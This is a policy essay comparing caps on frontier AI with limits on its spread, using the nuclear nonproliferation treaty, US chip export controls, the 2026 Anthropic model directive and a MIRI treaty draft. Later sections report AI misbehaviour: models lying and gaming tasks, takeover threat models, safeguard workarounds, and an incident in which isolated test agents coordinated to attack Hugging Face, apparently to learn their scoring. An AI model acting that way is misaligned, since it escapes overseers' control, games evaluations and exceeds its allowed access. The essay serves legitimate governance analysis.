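# Capping frontier AI or limiting its spread: lessons from the nuclear nonproliferation bargain

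## The nuclear treaty and the two kinds of limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. Governments and companies that worry about what these systems could do can limit them in two basic ways. A cap limits how capable the most advanced systems may become, or how fast they may improve, and it binds only the leaders because no one else is near it. A spread limit restricts who may obtain advanced AI or the chips, models and methods needed to build it, so it applies to everyone except the leaders. A government or company can want both limits, or offer one in return for the other.

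Diplomats faced the same choice with nuclear weapons. Arms controllers call the growth of existing arsenals vertical proliferation and the spread of weapons to new states horizontal proliferation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, deals with both. Most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but their latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

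According to the course text Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the first backers of a treaty, in the late 1950s, focused on horizontal limits. They feared mainly that new nuclear states might set off wars between the superpowers or between smaller countries. Many governments without the bomb came to see horizontal and vertical limits as inseparable. After the 2000 review conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a foreign-policy think tank, argued that international support for horizontal goals relies on vertical reductions. It quoted Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, who described the treaty as an exchange in which some states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and the others commit to giving theirs up eventually.

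### What the parties promised

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), contains the treaty's eleven articles. Article IX(3), the treaty's central definition, limits nuclear-weapon states to those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so, China only about two years before the cutoff. No later test could qualify a country, so India, which exploded a device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

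Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons a nuclear-weapon state may build for itself.

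Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities. A state that joins late must open talks with the agency no later than the day it deposits its ratification, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, if a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the case goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. All parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards.

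In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel separates out plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that the negotiators left the right largely undefined when it came to producing nuclear explosive fuels.

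Article VI is the treaty's only operative provision on vertical proliferation. Each party undertakes to pursue good-faith negotiations on "effective measures" for stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces.

Article X lets any state leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article also required the parties to meet after twenty-five years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty for a fixed time or indefinitely. In May 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely.

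The treaty places stricter duties on non-nuclear-weapon states than on nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the bomb on the day it joins, and within months it must give foreign officials access to its nuclear plants and records. Article VI requires nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or warhead numbers and provides for no inspections, so a government can talk for decades and maintain that it has done its duty. The amendment rules also favor the nuclear-weapon states, because Article VIII requires all five to vote for any change.

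Two things soften this picture a little. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, an official history of the talks, non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their civilian industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear powers' industries would not be inspected. In December 1967 the United States therefore offered to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain followed. These offers addressed the commercial grievance but did not limit either country's weapons. Second, although Article VI is weak, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview page, describes it as the only binding commitment to disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have made in a multilateral treaty.

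### How Article VI got in, and why it is so soft

The United States had first proposed a more radical arrangement, the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international body would have owned and controlled all nuclear resources. This would have been both a cap and a limit on spread. The plan failed, and by the early 1960s four countries had the bomb. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, a prediction that Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, revisits in the magazine Asterisk. Civilian reactors added to the danger. The U.S. Department of State cites an estimate from the period that by 1985 the world's reactors would produce enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day.

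Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, had been pressing the United Nations to act since 1958. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll describes how Aiken took the deadlock over disarmament as given and looked for a first step that both blocs could accept. He got it in December 1961 with General Assembly resolution 1665, which called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not hand over weapons, or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. An Irish delegate, Ronan (1961), wrote in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that Aiken thought it much easier to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than to persuade their owners to give them up. Ronan also explained that the resolution passed unanimously because the Irish arranged for the Assembly to adopt it by acclamation, without a vote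 in which France would have abstained.

The Irish resolution called only for a limit on spread, which drew objections at once. India supported the text but insisted that this did not mean accepting, in principle, that the existing nuclear powers could go on making weapons. O'Driscoll found that Ireland's own deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, had attacked the idea in January 1961 over sovereignty and inequality.

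In resolution 2028 of November 1965, the General Assembly called for a treaty that would set "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and be a step towards disarmament. Washington and Moscow were instead arguing over the multilateral force, a NATO nuclear fleet that the United States and its allies were discussing. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb. Each superpower put forward its own draft treaty in 1965, and neither would move on this point. They began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva on 24 August 1967. The drafts left Article III, on inspections, blank, according to the United Nations yearbook for that year. They mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, among the statements of intention.

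*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects declassified American records of the following months for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. On 19 September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee that the draft lacked the acceptable balance the Assembly had asked for, and proposed a separate article on disarmament. His article applied only to the nuclear-weapon states, which would negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on specific goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the liquidation of existing stockpiles.

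The list was dropped, and so was the phrase "all speed". American delegates had warned Washington that the phrase "might make it possible at review conferences to charge nuclear powers with failure". They also wanted the article to mention verification, but the Soviet side refused, and the two sides settled on the vaguer "effective measures". Alexei Roshchin, the chief Soviet negotiator, saw no harm in including an article that acknowledged further negotiations, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". In February 1968 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the nuclear powers' obligations had become considerably weaker. She got the words "at an early date" restored and "nuclear" inserted before "disarmament".

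The superpowers were not solely responsible for the softness of the commitment. Castañeda had told the committee that to insist on specific disarmament measures in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a treaty. In the ENDC record of a later meeting, the Canadian delegate quotes with approval his explanation that the nuclear powers could not promise in advance to conclude agreements with one another, but could promise to start negotiating in good faith. He had a point, because a promise to reach agreement with a rival is partly a promise about the rival's behaviour. Any government that promised to cap its AI in step with another would face the same difficulty.

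India thought the resulting draft worthless. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from an Indian defence research institute, sets out the official objections: the draft did not conform to resolution 2028, it set no time limit for ending vertical proliferation, and its disarmament clause was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Non-nuclear states had also asked for guarantees against nuclear attack, but got them only outside the treaty, in a Security Council resolution and declarations by three of the nuclear powers. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's printed list shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and that the abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina and France.

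Sources disagree about how much Article VI, the pledge to disarm, mattered to the deal. A lecture in a UN law library (United Nations, 2009) treats it as central, arguing that the treaty was no "free gift" to the five nuclear powers, which gave peaceful technology and the pledge in return. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat and historian of the treaty, goes further in a text on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. He holds that the other states would have refused to renounce the bomb without the pledge. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers*, however, finds that the negotiators gave relatively little attention to Articles IV and VI. NATO's nuclear arrangements and the reach of inspections caused the British far more trouble.

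The two accounts are mostly compatible. British files show what worried a nuclear power. American files show that officials accepted the Mexican and Swedish wording expressly to win non-aligned votes, so they at least believed the clause would influence those states. It is harder to know whether it did. Burr allows that some non-nuclear states may already have concluded that the treaty would make their own regions safer, and he suggests that archives overseas hold the answer.

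### What frontier AI is made of

A treaty on nuclear weapons could work by controlling uranium and plutonium, because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other. AI has no single ingredient like that. A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and producing it takes chips, data and methods. Developers run huge numbers of chips in data centres for weeks or months. Engineers often count the chips' processing power, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The data includes text, code and images, and the methods are the algorithms, training recipes and a lot of practical know-how. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does well at predicting the data or at the tasks its developers set. After that, anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating this work.

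Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects, few firms can make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found several that treat the supply chain for advanced chips much as the nuclear regime treats fissile material. Robichaud (Asterisk, 2023) also took computing power to be the likely choke point, since outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters. He cautioned that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a cluster is being used for good or harm, a difficulty that has no close nuclear counterpart.

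A company can guard a model's weights, which are stored as a file, but a single theft is enough for them to spread. If the developer publishes them (an open-weight model), no one can recall the copies. Even when the weights are well guarded, a rival can gain part of the model's ability by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Methods spread through papers and through people who change jobs. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the key ideas of an AI project would leak even with wartime security, and that rivals would stay close behind. Data is probably the least promising thing to restrict, since so much of it is already on the open internet.

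Either kind of limit can target the same inputs. An export rule that stops a country from buying chips is a spread limit. A ceiling on the compute used in any single training run is a cap, and checking it would mean sending inspectors into the leaders' data centres. Inspectors under the NPT have no comparable right to enter American or Russian weapons plants.

### Legitimacy, and what it might change

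An arrangement like the NPT needs states' willing cooperation as well as inspections and export controls. That cooperation may depend on legitimacy, the belief among those bound by a rule that it deserves to be obeyed, whether or not anyone enforces it. This belief can come from a fair procedure, a fair division of burdens, or kept promises.

The NPT's record on procedure is mixed. The two superpowers wrote its core in private, then let other states change it, through seven versions by the U.S. Department of State's count. American delegates understood that non-aligned states would treat the response to Mexico's amendments as a test of whether the superpowers meant to force a finished text on them. The treaty does badly on burdens, and its drafters knew it. In April 1967 a State Department planner wrote of other states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Nobody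 could judge the treaty's promises in 1968, because they depended on conduct after signature, and the nuclear powers' conduct has been in dispute ever since.

The NPT's drafters relied heavily on Article VI's promise to negotiate disarmament. Burr quotes the scholar Matthew Harries, who sees the article's main political contribution as making clear that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states "was intended to be temporary". An unequal division of burdens is easier to accept if it will end, so a state that stops believing the promise has reason to resent the division. A limit on the spread of AI with no such promise could not be defended as temporary. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who studied the failure of the Baruch plan and warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

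A regime's legitimacy could affect whether states join it, whether they comply with its rules, or whether they help to strengthen and enforce it. A state can do one of these without the others. France declined to sign the NPT in 1968 but announced that it would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty". Iraq joined and ran a secret weapons programme anyway. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of rules that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol applies only in states that have volunteered for it, 140 of them when Robichaud wrote, and a party to the NPT can decline it without breaking a promise.

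Joining the NPT still matters to enforcement in one way, because a state that ratifies it makes a binding legal commitment. *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, points out that this gave other states a solid basis for coercive action against any party that disregarded the commitment. But coercion needs other governments to vote for sanctions, tighten export controls and share information, and the NPT obliges them to do rather little of that. A government that thinks the treaty unfair can remain a party, follow all its rules and still vote against the next inspection measure.

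## The case for limiting the spread of AI

People who want to limit the spread of AI accept the inequality this creates because they think the danger depends mainly on how many actors hold the technology. Intelligence services can watch a few holders, and governments can threaten them with retaliation. Neither is practical with thousands of holders, and if the technology is destructive enough, one reckless or malicious holder could cause a catastrophe.

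A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 0.5 percent for five holders and 63 percent for a thousand. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that all holders are equally careful. Holders that are racing each other may take much larger risks. If two rivals each run a 10 percent risk, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent, about the same as with 210 of the careful holders, and limiting the spread of AI does nothing to slow their race.

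### Deterring states and denying terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument at length in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose deterrence between the great powers. If Washington or Beijing tried to dominate the other through AI, its rival could tamper with the training run, hack the data centre's cooling or, at worst, fire missiles at it. Each side knows this, so each has a reason to hold back.

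Deterrence only works on actors that others can find and that have something to lose. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, too unpredictable to deter, so they want to limit what these actors can do. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. With step-by-step help from an AI system, a similar group might instead make a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, can copy itself.

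The argument also depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders, at least in some fields. Hendrycks and colleagues think it does in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. They think it also does in power and water systems, whose operators often run old software that they cannot patch without interrupting service. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend, and that technology that favours defenders should spread widely. So their case is for limiting particular dangerous abilities, not AI in general. Someone who thinks defenders can keep up in one of these fields has little reason to accept the limit there.

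Evidence of misuse so far only partly supports the argument. Several AI companies have caught criminals and state-backed hackers using their models. The evidence on biology is mostly about what models could do. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, but making a weapon takes more than answering questions. They also mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that its user instructed to cause harm, and concede that it was impotent.

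Their proposals cover chips, information and the models that the public uses. For chips, the goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips and the recipient, though trusted buyers could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that chips were at their recorded locations, and would witness the disposal of old chips. A chip can also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, which is enough to tell whether it is in the right country. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they periodically received a new cryptographic signature.

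Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that frontier models need a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that a terrorist would need as much, because better methods keep lowering the compute required to reach any fixed level of ability.

They want AI companies to protect model weights and research ideas from terrorists and from insiders who would leak them, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Doing so would take years and require removing many of the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about publication, and suggest that an international agreement should prohibit the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.

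For models that the public can use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training the models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking identities so that verified virologists can ask questions that anonymous users may not. They do not expect any of these measures to work forever. They describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time for governments to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure harder to attack.

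### Keeping a lead over China

A separate argument for limiting the spread of AI is that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, makes the official case in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau expects advanced AI to speed up military planning, improve autonomous weapons and make cyberattacks more powerful, and it expects some governments to use AI to monitor their citizens without regard for human rights. It quotes a presidential memorandum warning that misuse of AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide". American export law already treats technological leadership as a matter of national security. Withholding American technology protects that lead if a rival needs the technology to catch up.

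The two arguments differ on China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat China as an existing power that the United States must deter and should also recruit. They point out that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and they hope China will come to guard its own AI chips for the same reason. They oppose an American project to monopolise superintelligence because China would probably sabotage it. Those who want democracies to keep their lead see China as the main country to exclude.

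This affects what a fair limit could look like. The nuclear treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state less than four years after its first test, which is consistent with the aim of keeping the number of holders low. A limit meant to preserve leadership gives China no such place and sets no date or condition for ending its exclusion. It is also less useful against terrorists, who can misuse a model without owning any chips. American controls partly serve both aims, but their details mostly follow the aim of preserving leadership.

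### Chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, and some of the machines for making them, to China. The controls also cover many chips that foreign firms make with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and intelligence use as its reason, but the restrictions applied to the whole country. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that controls aimed only at military buyers do not work because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial AI available to the army. CSIS describes one aim of the rules as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries.

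CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the first version relied too heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable, and Chinese firms could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The bureau changed the technical limits in October 2023. Its main measure is now "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do some slower chips that have high performance for their size.

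The 2023 revision also added more countries and began requiring a licence for chips that companies headquartered in China install in other countries. The bureau had to remind exporters of this rule in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need to handle large models.

The policy then loosened for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exporters applying to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that American customers have received,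 and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.

Nvidia and AMD stood to gain from this change, and American chip buyers got priority. The change is harder to reconcile with either argument for limiting spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so improve its ability to build frontier models. Stricter controls instead help American AI developers, because their Chinese competitors have less compute, and probably also help Chinese chipmakers, because the strongest foreign chips are kept out of their home market.

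### The diffusion rule and its three tiers

The Biden administration's last major control was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any country unless an exception applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that even an ally could lose chips to theft or resale, and that Chinese companies had already bought them through foreign subsidiaries. The exceptions divided countries into three tiers.

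The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain rules, including a ban on passing the chips on to companies outside the group. The bottom tier consisted of China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, for which the existing strict rules remained.

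All other countries, including Poland, India and Brazil, were in the middle. Buyers there could get a small number of chips with only a notice to the bureau. Larger orders counted against each country's fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027. A data-centre operator that accepted strict security conditions could apply for "validated" status, which would let it buy much more. The bureau said the ordinary allocation would let these countries build "any AI models short of the frontier", so the rule limited most companies there to models just below the leaders'.

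The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. It exempted open-weight models, which is a large exemption if the worry is terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues want nearly the opposite, a ban on releasing the weights of an AI virologist. The rule also added no restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a company in the middle tier that could not get enough chips to train its own frontier model could still pay an American developer for access to one. American AI companies therefore stood to gain customers, and cloud companies based in the top tier had an advantage in building data centres, while chipmakers stood to lose orders.

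The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Both industry and American allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau formally removed most of it.

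### Renting chips abroad

A company can rent chips in a data centre in another country, send its data over the internet and collect the finished model. The Institute for Security and Technology called this a "path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to bring remote use into line with the limits on shipping chips.

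The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

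Small customers and companies from other countries can go on renting. But the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement as long as the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one, so American cloud companies gain most.

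### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least eighteen months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it targets remote use by Chinese companies. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking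 machines by the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, and require American permission before companies service restricted machines in China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already denounced the bills in July.

ASML has the most to lose, since it expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. American makers of chip equipment would probably gain, because they already face restrictions at home that their foreign competitors can partly avoid. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. In 2025 it lobbied against a similar measure. At a hearing on 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were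 getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal notes that Nvidia now plans to make many foreign cloud customers install its tracking software, so it could help enforce the restrictions.

### Limits on the models themselves

Developers can also limit who uses a finished model. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, which attackers can exploit as easily as the software's owners can fix them. Selective release gives defenders a head start, but it also gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage over firms without access and leaves the choice of defenders to a private company.

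In June Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Fable was meant to give the public Mythos's abilities behind strong safeguards.

On 12 June, a few days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

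The department did not publish the letter. The fullest account of it is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown. According to press reports it cites, an American company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed that this was serious. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, that the flaws the model had found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It conceded that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass.

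The directive went further than earlier controls in two ways. It treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally did not count as one. It also covered every foreigner, although one of the regulations it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls that breadth "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

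Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security also raised the concern that the government had singled out one company, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Some observers suspected that the company had been targeted for other reasons. A public explanation could have settled this, but the department gave none at the time.

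The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 American organisations got the model back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic, which had agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, began restoring access the next day.

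Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their models during those eighteen days, and the first organisations to get Mythos back also had a head start over everyone else. But Mayer Brown report that the government also asked another developer to limit its release, and that on 26 June the developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

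An order like this works only because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same order would have had almost no effect. Governments can therefore control the most cautious developers most easily.

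## The case for capping the most advanced AI

The order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June controlled who could use the two models but did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger one. People who want a cap think such restrictions do not address the worst danger, that a developer loses control of its own system.

### Losing control at the frontier

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argue for capping the most advanced AI in support of a draft treaty. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They start from the fact that no one can read a model's weights well enough to predict what it will do in situations unlike its training, or edit them to give it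 a particular goal. Meanwhile, models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks.

Developers have not solved easier versions of this problem. Users can still get around a model's safeguards, and models sometimes lie to users or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. People can live with these failures as long as they can notice them, switch the model off and try again. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave people unable to do so. It might disempower humanity deliberately, to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

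If they are right, the danger appears first wherever capability is highest, and keeping the technology from others does little to reduce it. In the earlier example of two rivals racing, shutting one out cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 19 percent to 10 percent. A limit on spread can do no more than that unless the remaining developer becomes more careful once it has no competition.

The probabilities people give for such a catastrophe are based on opinion rather than measurement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept far less than a 10 percent risk in the nuclear industry. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller has much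 less reason to support a cap.

An incident in July 2026 gave the argument some evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

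Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, although he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. The attack better supports the more modest claim that limits on spread would not prevent every loss of control. Every limit described so far would let OpenAI, an established American company, keep frontier AI, and it still failed to control its own agents.

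The strongest models also exist for months before the public can use them. On 4 December Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Rules about customers and exports don't restrict a developer's own use of its unreleased models.

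### A treaty and a bill to stop development

The MIRI draft is the most detailed proposal for a cap. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

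The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a plausible 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of this size could therefore do some unapproved training, but it could hardly break the main ban.

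Better methods would slowly make a limit on compute alone ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The draft's supporters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the cap effective.

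They expect the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), even if that takes decades. They admit that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse some of the monitoring.

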